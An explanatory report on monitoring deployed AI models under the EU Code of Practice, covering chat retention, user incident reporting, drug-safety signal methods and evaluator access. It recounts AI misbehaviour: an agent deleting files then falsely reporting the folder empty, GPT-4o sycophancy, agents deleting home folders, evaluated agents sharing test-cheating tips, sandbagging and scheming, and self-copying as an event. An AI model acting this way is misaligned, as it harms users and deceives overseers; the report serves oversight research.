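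| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer where security or the law requires it, with no fixed limit |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default, which the user can change; up to 72 hours if the user turns history off | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen them |

Anthropic's terms are the most specific about misuse. Under these terms, after two years the company may still hold a score marking a conversation as dangerous when it no longer has the text. A user who wanted to contest the score would have no text to cite.

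The Code's five-year retention period also does not help if the user deleted an unflagged chat 60 days before the developer learned of an attack. Storing all chats for longer would solve this, but keeping a billion conversations for the sake of a few is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's storage limitation principle.

### The case against broad scanning, and the reply

A lawful scan of users' chats can still be objectionable. It treats every user as a possible suspect, and people who know about it may stop asking about depression, an abortion or a crime they witnessed. Chemists and toxicologists will trigger more than their share of false alarms. Hackers, litigants and police forces also seek stored chats for purposes the user never considered. A company that has built a scanner to detect chats about nerve agents can easily adapt it to detect something else, such as insults to a head of state.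 A careful attacker can avoid the scan altogether by downloading an open-weight model.

People who favour scanning every prompt for safety reasons reply that some harms are too rare to find by sampling and too serious to investigate only afterwards. The developer's computers already process every prompt to answer it, so also scoring it for risk adds little intrusion if nobody sees the score. Some attackers can manage without the best models, but they are probably not the only ones worth stopping.

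The reply is convincing for automated scoring with a narrow target. It is much less convincing for long storage of everyone's chats, which creates most of the privacy risk and adds the least to detection. It also does not address the worry that new targets could be added later. A developer could partly address that worry by publishing the list of things it scans for and announcing any additions.

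### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The package's AI part became the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, but its data part is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations can start only after that. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and the responsible committees' draft report would put tighter limits on using data for AI training (Advertising Information Group, *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026*, 2026). Signatories can expect the present rules to apply until well into 2027.

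White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the EDPB and EDPS opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, and that member states rejected it. The member states' text would instead add an article under which coded data are not personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that companies processing data on another's behalf would remain under the GDPR. A developer's own logs would therefore stay personal data, as would the copies it gives to contractors who review flags.

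A new Article 88 bis would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, which presumably includes searching a chatbot's logs for misuse. The privacy group noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights. According to KIberblick, the article would leave the balancing test in place. That reading is more convincing because the article refers to the existing legitimate-interests provision, which contains the test. But noyb is right that the safeguards the member states added, such as the right to object, would apply anyway.

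For misuse monitoring, the article would mostly confirm what is already likely. The member states' exception for sensitive data would not help much either. As KIberblick describes it, the exception covers traces of sensitive data that end up in training data by accident, and a company that finds them must delete them if it can. But an investigator who finds political opinions in a propaganda operation's chats needs to keep them.

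## Reports from users and affected people

A user can tell a developer what happened after a chat ended, which the developer's logs do not record. The user can also let staff read the conversation, so the developer does not have to search everyone's chats to find it.

Four of the eleven example methods in Measure 3.5 depend on people coming forward: end-user feedback, reporting channels (anonymous or not), incident forms and frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders. A signatory can reject any of these methods after considering it, but must tell people about any existing direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

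### One report from start to finish

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to tidy a folder of invoices. The agent deletes three years of records and then tells her the folder was already empty.

To report this in ChatGPT, she would tap the thumbs-down icon under the message, tap "Select an issue" and choose "Safety or Legal concern", according to an OpenAI help page. But she might not think to use the thumbs-down icon. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and report it through a prototype. Some of those with a serious or technical problem took the thumbs for a simple vote and searched the menus for a way to report the problem instead. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs and adding a separate "Report a problem" option.

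The bookkeeper should only have to fill in the parts of the form that the product can't. A person harmed by someone else's use of the model can supply much less information, as the table shows.

| Field | User reporting from inside the product | Affected person without the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product adds it | Usually unknown |
| Prompt, output and tools the model used | Product attaches them | At best a copy of the output |
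| Date | Product adds the time of the chat, user adds the time of the harm | Date of the harm |
| What happened, to whom, and whether it is still going on | User | Affected person |
| Permission to inspect the chat | User | Cannot give it for someone else |
| Contact details | Account or email, ideally optional | Email, ideally optional |

Signatories need most of this information anyway if the event turns out to be a serious incident. Measure 9.2 requires the dates, the harm, the victim, the model involved and the chain of events, and later the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

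The permission should specify which conversation staff may read and how far back they may go. One of the eBay users disliked the idea of sending a session record without knowing how much it contained. Mistral's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* sets broad terms, under which anyone who reports content gives the company a worldwide right to access it for as long as intellectual property rights last. The bookkeeper's permission also doesn't settle the data protection rights of the customers named in her invoices.

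Companies should then triage the reports so that a person immediately sees any that mention a death, an injury or damage to important systems, because the Code sets short deadlines for telling the AI Office. Under the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory has two days after becoming aware of its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. It is unclear whether a company is "aware" of a report that nobody has opened, but failing to open it would be a poor defence.

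The bookkeeper's report is less urgent. An investigator would open the chat, check that the agent did what she describes, try to reproduce it, and look for duplicates. Duplicates are easy to miss because another user may have written only "it wiped my photos", so it makes sense to group reports by model version and behaviour. The merged record should keep the number of reports and their dates, since a sudden rise after an update suggests that the update caused the problem.

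OpenAI did something similar for Codex, its coding agent, after users complained in autumn 2025 that it had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team added categories and a text box to its feedback command and linked each report to the conversation and the exact hardware that had run it. The team was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day. It found several small faults but no single large one. For example, it traced reports of Codex switching languages mid-sentence to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

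A fault of that size is hard to find from complaints alone. It would affect at most 2,500 of a million sessions, and if users reported one in a hundred of those, the company would get at most 25 reports. Staff could easily overlook these among hundreds of unrelated complaints unless someone grouped them.

Finally, the bookkeeper should get a reply. A case number and a sentence about the outcome would be enough. The case number would also let anonymous reporters check on their report and answer questions without giving a name. Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of what happens to feedback.

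### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral offer

All three companies accept reports through the web as well as any buttons in their products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channels | Thumbs-down menu; web form | Thumbs-down button; safety email address; web forms | Web form |
| Reports about someone else's shared chat | Yes, without signing in | Yes, by button or form | Yes, with a link to the chat |
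| Identity | Confidential | Email reports show the sender's address | Name and email required, except for child sexual abuse material |
| Reply | Acknowledges receipt | No stated promise | May tell the reporter about action taken |

OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says that people can report a shared conversation without signing in. OpenAI's *Report Content* promises that the company will notify the owner of the content if it acts on a report sent through its web form, but does not promise to notify the person who sent the report.

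Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites reports from any "user or member of the public" and asks for enough detail to reproduce a safety problem. Anthropic has a separate form for "universal jailbreaks" (techniques that reliably get past the model's safeguards) that concern biological threats. After a warning, the company may stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces the company's usage policy, which mentions the thumbs-down button.

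The web forms work best for illegal or offensive content. Mistral's form has fields for a category, a link, a description, the reason the content is illegal or breaks the rules, contact details and a country. This closely matches what the EU's Digital Services Act requires in a notice about illegal content, including the exception for child abuse. The form suits requests to take down a shared chat, but it has no field for the model version or for any harm that followed, and someone without a link to the chat can't complete it.

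People affected by an AI agent will often have no chat to link to. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents spent about two months of 2026 using DseWiki, a German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which gave the moderators a clue about whom to contact that random names would not have given. The agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal evaluations, so post-market monitoring would not strictly have covered them, but an agent already on the market could cause the same problem. An incident form for such cases would have to accept a web address, a set of account names or a server log in place of a chat.

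### What user reports have caught

The best-known case shows that user feedback can help cause a fault as well as expose one. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

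OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the high-scoring kind. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

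The same preference then made the update look good in testing, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It then monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of users' complaints from that of its other signals.

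A written complaint can explain what is wrong with an answer, while a thumbs-up only records that someone liked it. This difference matters most for manipulation, because people may well enjoy being manipulated. A signatory would repeat OpenAI's mistake if it cited high approval ratings in its Model Report as evidence of safety.

In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. The company could not at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its own staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* eventually blamed three separate changes:

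- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April and credited the users who had sent reports through its feedback command or posted examples that staff could reproduce. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. These faults affected quality, not safety, but a safety fault that appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour would be just as hard to find. A company might also discount complaints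 about such a fault if its own test results looked fine, as they did in this case.

User reports have also revealed misbehaving agents. In July 2026, two developers complained publicly that GPT-5.6 had irreversibly deleted their files. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI investigated "a handful" of such cases and found that most occurred when users had given the model full access without a sandbox. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* points out that OpenAI's own documentation had already said that the model tended to take destructive actions without asking. OpenAI therefore already knew about what the Code calls a propensity, and the user reports showed its effects.

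### Why many people never report

There appears to be no public figure for the share of harmful answers that users report. Calculating one would require knowing how many harmful answers went unreported, and only the developers have the data to estimate that. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts on X about AI systems that appeared to deceive or work against their users, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest. Estimating how much higher would require the developers' internal monitoring data.

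Some users don't report problems because they have nowhere obvious to do so. Of the 40 popular products with AI features that Frik and colleagues inspected, eight had no feedback tool, and some others had one on the website but not in the mobile app. Where a tool listed problems to choose from, the list always covered quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, found that ChatGPT's reporting system fell short of baseline expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

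Other users don't recognise what they have seen, or can't share it. *Scheming in the wild* suggests that less technical people may not think an agent's odd behaviour is worth mentioning, and that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Wording can also affect what users report. When the eBay users saw "unsafe" in a list of problems, they thought mainly of physical danger.

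Many people also doubt that anyone will read their report, sometimes with good reason. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, found that a few who tried to report harm were deflected, blamed or ignored. A moderator at the companion app Replika sent one of them a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the safeguards.

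These studies are better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often each reason applies. The companion study relies on only a few accounts. Frik and colleagues worked with eBay, tested only eBay users and inspected only free, English-language products.

The most seriously harmed people may be unable to report the harm. In February 2026, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle died, probably from uncontrolled seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her to come off her seizure medication rapidly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor (Cara, 2026, *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*). No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, the only person who saw the advice trusted it, so she had no reason to flag it with a thumbs-down button.

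Relatives can fill part of this gap if a form accepts second-hand accounts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analysed 185 reports, had a separate questionnaire for such accounts. Its questions, which a parent could answer without seeing the chat, covered how the reporter was related to the affected person, whether that person was a minor, whether they had said that the AI was conscious or alive, and whether they had withdrawn from other people.

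### Regular dialogue with affected groups

Some organisations hear about many cases that individuals would never report to a developer. For example, a poison control centre might hear from five families in a month about the same bad advice from a chatbot. Suicide prevention lines, teachers, election officials and volunteers who run public websites are in a similar position. A signatory could meet such groups every few months to ask what has changed, and give them a named contact for urgent cases between meetings.

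Under the Code, signatories should consider "frequent" dialogues, so a single consultation before release would not count. The Code doesn't define "affected stakeholders" or set an agenda for the dialogues. One of its recitals mentions both expert and lay representatives, which suggests that a panel made up only of academics would be too narrow.

There is little public evidence of what such meetings have found. Their main weakness is that the company chooses whom to invite, and may prefer groups that are easy to work with. The company could reduce this problem by publishing the list of participants and letting other groups apply. The meetings are also a poor way to measure how common a problem is, because each group sees only the people who come to it for help.

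### Which risks people can report

Of the four risks that every signatory must assess, loss of control is the one where user reports are most useful, as long as the misbehaviour has visible results. The bookkeeper knew that her folder had been full, but she would have had nothing to report if the agent had instead switched off a security log that she never read.

Reports are less reliable for detecting manipulation. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was blatant, but someone whose political views shift slightly over six months of conversations with a model probably won't notice, and may rate the chats highly. Family members might see the change without knowing its cause.

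Unsafe advice is not one of the four risks, but it can lead to a death or serious injury that the signatory must report. Users can also report unsafe advice before it causes harm. For example, if a pharmacist tells a user that a chatbot suggested a dangerous dose, the user can report this near miss, which the developer might never recognise in its logs.

Reports provide much less information about cyber offence and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because people who misuse a model have no reason to report themselves. Their victims see the attack but can't see that a model was used. The editors who received articles from the Iranian campaign's invented journalists could have complained to OpenAI only if they had suspected both that the journalists were fake and that ChatGPT had been used. Anthropic's jailbreak form can help with biological risks, because some people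 who find a way past the safeguards want the company to fix it.

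## What drug-safety reporting shows about voluntary reports

Nobody knows what share of harmful AI answers users report, but researchers have repeatedly measured the share of harmful drug reactions that get reported. Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports since the 1960s and have developed statistical methods for finding real dangers among many unreliable reports.

Pharmacovigilance, the field of drug-safety monitoring, exists because trials before approval are too small to find rare side effects. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, but a million patients may take the drug in its first year on sale.

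### From a suspected side effect to a warning

If a woman develops a severe rash two weeks after starting a new drug, she, her doctor or her pharmacist can report it to the national medicines authority or the manufacturer. European Union rules require only a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the rash, not proof. The rules also allow reports of medication errors, misuse and abuse.

The manufacturer has much less choice. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as later amended, divides the duties as follows:

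| Who | What they must or may do |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must record every suspected reaction it learns of; must file serious ones from anywhere in the world within 15 days and non-serious ones from the EU within 90 |
| National authority | Must record reports from patients and health professionals and pass them on within the same time limits |
| Doctors and pharmacists | May report; member states must encourage them and can oblige them |
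| Patients | May report; member states must encourage them |

Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) predicted that new EU medicines laws would be formally adopted only by the end of 2026, followed by a 24-month transition for many of the provisions.

The reports go into a shared database called EudraVigilance. On 11 March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved the data from its equivalent database into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which will eventually combine reports on medicines, vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics and several other products. The FDA explains that the drug reports follow an international format and that staff code the events with terms from a medical dictionary called MedDRA. Without such a dictionary, a computer might treat "skin peeling" and "blistering rash" as unrelated problems.

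Software then summarises the reports for each combination of drug and event, often monthly, and flags unusual combinations. Experts read the flagged cases and check whether the rash began after the patient took the drug, whether an illness or another medicine could explain it, and whether other data, such as hospital records, also suggest a link. If they conclude that the drug is probably responsible, the regulator can change the leaflet, restrict the drug's use or take it off the market.

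Very few reports lead to a change. In 2016, EudraVigilance received more than 1.2 million reports, according to Pink Sheet (2017), a trade publication. The European Medicines Agency reviewed more than 2,000 potential signals, and its expert committee assessed 94 of them. Twenty-eight of the assessed signals led to changes in the product information, or about one for every 43,000 reports.

### The proportional reporting ratio

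A widely used drug can collect more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer, so regulators can't compare the safety of drugs just by counting reports. The proportional reporting ratio instead divides the share of one drug's reports that concern a particular event by the same share for all other drugs.

The method would work in the same way for AI models. Suppose a shared database held 7,000 reports, and 1,000 of them were about one model:

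| | Reports about malware | Reports about anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in question | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

The ratio is (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)). Malware accounts for 3% of the reports on this model and 1% of the reports on the others, so the ratio is 3.

The usual thresholds for a signal are a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. If malware reports were spread evenly, this model would have about 13 of them, but it has 30, which gives a chi-squared of about 27. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a 2026 study of antibiotics, used these thresholds and corrected for multiple testing, because checking thousands of combinations will produce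 some high ratios by luck.

Another approach uses the lower bound of the ratio's 95% confidence interval. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), a threshold on this lower bound worked better alone than with an extra threshold on the ratio itself. In the example, the lower bound is about 1.9, above the threshold of 1. A model with only three malware reports out of 100 would also have a ratio of 3, but its lower bound would be just under 1 and its chi-squared just under 4, so it would not count as a signal.

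The formula uses only reports, so it leaves out how many people used each model and how many incidents nobody reported. A ratio of 3 therefore doesn't mean the model is three times as likely to help someone write malware. If one model caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals, malware would make up the same share of its reports as of theirs, and the ratio would be 1.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If an update made the model rude and 2,000 people complained, malware's share of the reports about the model would fall from 3% to 1%. The ratio would drop to 1, although the model would be just as useful to criminals as before.

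The FDA gives similar warnings about its own data. Reports are unverified and may be duplicates, and they can't show whether a drug caused an event or how often the event occurs.

The ratio is still useful for deciding what to investigate. The European Medicines Agency tested whether it would have prompted earlier investigations of 532 side effects that regulators had added to the product information of 191 medicines. In about 54% of the cases with a clinically important report, regulators using the ratio would have found the problem significantly earlier than they did through routine work, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010). That is a good result for a calculation that needs four numbers, but it also means that regulators can't rely on the ratio alone.

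### How many side effects go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the standard estimate of the share of side effects that go unreported. It covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked for side effects intensively, for example by following hospital patients, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not.

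In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported. Each report stands for between five and six side effects at 82%, about 17 at 94%, and 50 at 98%. A regulator therefore can't multiply its number of reports by 17 and expect to get close to the real number of side effects.

Most serious reactions went unreported too. In five studies of general practice, 80% of serious reactions were not reported, compared with 95% of all reactions. The figure for serious reactions was 95% in five hospital studies and 85% in the 19 studies that looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

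Reporting also varies greatly between places and conditions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Both groups of patients were very ill, so severity alone doesn't explain the difference.

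Hazell and Shakir's review is now 20 years old, and they called for research into whether online forms and direct reports from patients would help. Newer reviews are mostly about why people don't report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that found under-reporting was strongly related to what professionals knew and thought about reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question for patients. The 94% figure is therefore a rough guide to voluntary reporting in general, not a current rate for medicines, let alone for chatbots.

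Doctors have medical training, know which drug the patient took and in some countries have a legal duty to report. Chatbot users usually have none of these, so they are unlikely to report a much larger share of serious harm than doctors do. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of low risk when a signatory cites it in its Model Report.

### How publicity inflates reports

The number of reports can also rise even when a drug has not become more dangerous. The European Medicines Agency's guideline lists several causes, including publicity about an unfounded safety concern, rapid growth in use after launch, programmes that encourage patients to report, and duplicate reports. The FDA likewise warns that publicity and a drug's time on the market can affect how many reports it receives.

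How publicity affects the ratio depends on what the publicity is about. If a newspaper wrote about the example model's malware problem and 30 more people then reported malware, the ratio would rise from 3 to 5.8 without any change in the model. If the article were about the model in general, reports of every kind would probably increase and the ratio would change much less.

When voluntary reports rise, regulators often can't tell afterwards whether harm has increased or people have become more willing to report it. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, and reported deaths rose 2.7-fold. Serious reports grew four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions, so wider use of medicines can't be the whole explanation. But the reports alone don't show how much of the remaining rise came from more dangerous drugs and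 how much from more willingness to report.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked it to missing or severely shortened limbs in newborns. The manufacturer withdrew it in Germany that November. These malformations were normally so rare that a few cases were enough to alert doctors.

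The doctors had no official system to report to, and about 10,000 children were affected before the warnings came. The World Health Organization set up its international monitoring programme in response, as *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia* recounts.

Voluntary reports did much less to reveal that Vioxx, a painkiller Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of its users were older patients with arthritis, some of whom would have had a heart attack anyway, so a doctor treating one of them had little reason to suspect the drug. The decisive evidence came from clinical trials. Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo.

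AI harms differ in the same way. When an agent deletes a user's home folder, the harm is unusual and obvious, and a few such reports were enough for OpenAI to investigate. A model that slightly shifts its users' political views would be more like Vioxx, because people often change their minds for other reasons. Even a perfect report form would help little in that case, so the developer would need to compare people who used the model with similar people who did not.

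Companies can also obscure a danger in the reports they file. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which manufacturers disguised the nature of drug reactions they had to report. It also discusses the diet drug dexfenfluramine, which could cause dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs. A duty to report therefore works only if someone outside the company can check the reports.

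### What AI could copy

The standard form is the easiest part of drug-safety reporting to copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral ask different questions, so nobody could combine their reports without a lot of guesswork. A shared vocabulary would help too, though its terms shouldn't be too narrow. The European Medicines Agency treats two terms as synonyms if the person reporting couldn't reasonably be expected to choose between them. Few users could say whether an agent had deceived them or made a mistake, so a first report should probably have one category for both.

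Drug regulators also keep a list of "designated medical events", which are usually caused by a medicine. Experts review every report of one, regardless of the statistics. A similar list for AI might include an agent copying itself to another computer, or a laboratory accident that happened while someone was following a model's instructions. One credible report of either should be enough to start an investigation.

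Pooling the reports would let developers learn from one another's problems, and duties on companies would make the pool less dependent on goodwill. The AI Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. EU drug law goes further. Manufacturers must also report minor reactions, and they may not refuse to consider a patient's report. They must have a qualified person in the EU who is permanently responsible for their safety-monitoring system, and they must tell regulators how much of the drug they have sold and roughly how many people have taken it.

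AI developers have one advantage over drug companies in checking reports. A developer that has the conversation can run the same prompt 1,000 times on the same version of the model and count how often the model fails, whereas a doctor can't safely give a patient the same drug again to see whether a rash returns.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The statistical part of the drug system is harder to copy, for four reasons.

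**AI models change more often than drugs do.** A pill sold in March normally has the same ingredients as one sold in April, and routine screening relies on this when it assumes that the link between a drug and a side effect is constant over time. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in about six weeks in 2026, so a summary of that period would have mixed several different products. Reports on vaccines and other biological products should identify the batch, which partly solves this problem in medicine, and AI reports could record the model version in the same way. But 30 malware reports spread over ten versions would average only three per version, which may be too few to show a pattern.

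**Much of the harm is deliberate.** Drug reports cover misuse and abuse, but the European Medicines Agency advises against comparing how often people report them for different medicines. It calls such comparisons "both unnecessary and potentially misleading", because the abused drug's involvement is usually obvious and abuse of a sleeping pill means something different from abuse of a steroid.

This is a serious problem for the malware example, which makes this kind of comparison. One model's reports might come mostly from security researchers, while another model's users might never look for malware. The calculation would be more appropriate for accidental harms, such as deleted files or bad medical advice. For misuse, a developer would do better to track the number of reports on a single model over time. The agency suggests this for a "developing culture of abuse", but notes that researchers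 have done little to test such methods.

**AI use is hard to measure in a unit like a drug dose.** Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, measured under-reporting for two kinds of eye drops by comparing voluntary reports with an active study, both per 10,000 standard daily doses. Conversations with a model are not a comparable unit, because one might be a request for a recipe and another might be an agent working on a company's servers all night. Developers could still publish the number of conversations, users and agent hours for each model. Those figures would be crude, but drug sales are also a crude measure of use, since people don't take every pill they buy.

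**Each developer holds its own reports.** The ratio needs reports on other models for comparison. OpenAI could compare one of its models with its others, but a fault common to all of them would not stand out. Anthropic's reports would help only if both companies used the same categories and sent their reports to the same place. Public databases of AI incidents pool some cases, but mostly ones that have already attracted attention.

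### Proposals for AI, and the main objection

The fullest proposal for a similar reporting system for AI is *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University. It reviews 11 reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aviation, road vehicles and cyber incidents, nearly all run or backed by US government bodies. It recommends a mixed system in which developers would have to report a narrow set of very serious events, while users and downstream companies could report anything else voluntarily.

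They would also protect companies that report promptly and honestly from punishment, unless the company had been wilfully negligent. They model this on a US aviation scheme, run by NASA, that gives people who report their own mistakes some immunity from penalties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supports adverse event reporting for AI. It argues that reports from developers and users would reduce the gap between what companies know and what governments know.

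Gailmard and colleagues want compulsory reporting to be narrow because broad or vague duties could swamp the authorities with poor reports. This worry seems reasonable, given that 1.2 million reports lay behind 28 changes to drug information. But under a narrow system, regulators would lose the proportional reporting ratio, which needs many ordinary reports for comparison. If developers reported only catastrophes, cells b and d in the table would contain only a few other catastrophes.

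The main objection is that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents they report, as Raaj and McGregor (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Gailmard and colleagues accept this limitation and add that people can't report an event they don't recognise. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, there is also no agreed way to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time.

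Raaj and McGregor would keep incident reporting and model its use on disease surveillance, where officials expect incomplete data. A panel of experts would combine the incident data with their own knowledge to judge which of six phases a type of incident had reached. Their best example is self-driving cars, because US companies must report crashes and the distance driven provides a reliable denominator for calculating crash rates. They also try the approach on deepfakes, which have no such denominator.

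This objection is strong against ranking models by their number of reports, but much weaker against using reports to decide what to investigate. Drug regulators have experts read every report of a designated medical event without calculating any ratio, and the AI Office could do the same with serious incident reports. Statistical screening would require developers to pool their ordinary complaints as well, which the Code does not call for.

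## Independent evaluators and bug bounties

User reports reveal little about deliberate misuse, so a developer that wants to know how an attack might succeed needs outsiders to attempt one. The Code requires developers to give independent external evaluators access, but lists bug bounties, public leaderboards and research partnerships only as examples of information sources.

### What evaluators can test

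Under Measure 3.5, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, "an adequate number" of evaluators must have "adequate free access" to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with its chain of thought if available.

The last of these is often a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. If the released model answers none of ten dangerous laboratory questions, it may lack the information, or its safeguards may be blocking the answers. If the helpful-only version answers nine of the ten, the evaluator knows that only the safeguards keep users from getting that information, and can concentrate on trying to get past them.

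Access to the chain of thought also helps evaluators detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that assessors with this access identified cases of such "sandbagging", or of scheming, that they might not otherwise have found.

The Code doesn't define "adequate", and "free" probably means free of charge. A signatory can provide access over the internet, at its own offices, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the model's weights. A developer of an open-weight model may already provide much of this access, but if it has an unpublished helpful-only version, evaluators need access to that too.

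Appendix 3.5 separately requires signatories to have outside evaluators test the model before release, and to give them enough time, computing power and engineering support. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. A signatory that can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search can go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators access after release but lists none of these resources. A signatory could in theory meet the duty by giving three evaluators logins but too little computing power to finish a test. It would then have to argue that this access was "adequate", which would be difficult if the evaluators were testing AI agents, because a single test can run for hours.

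### The exemption for similarly safe models

A signatory does not have to give this access if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a company has a fully assessed model, A, and releases a smaller and cheaper one, B. B qualifies for the exemption if:

1. the company does not foresee any materially different way in which B could cause the harm;
2. B scores no higher than A on up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences;
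3. the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption applies to each risk separately. B might be exempt for biological weapons but not for cyber offence if it writes better code than A.

A model can serve as a reference model without a full assessment if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, the signatory knows enough about it, and the signatory has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The signatory must justify the comparison in its Model Report so the AI Office can check it.

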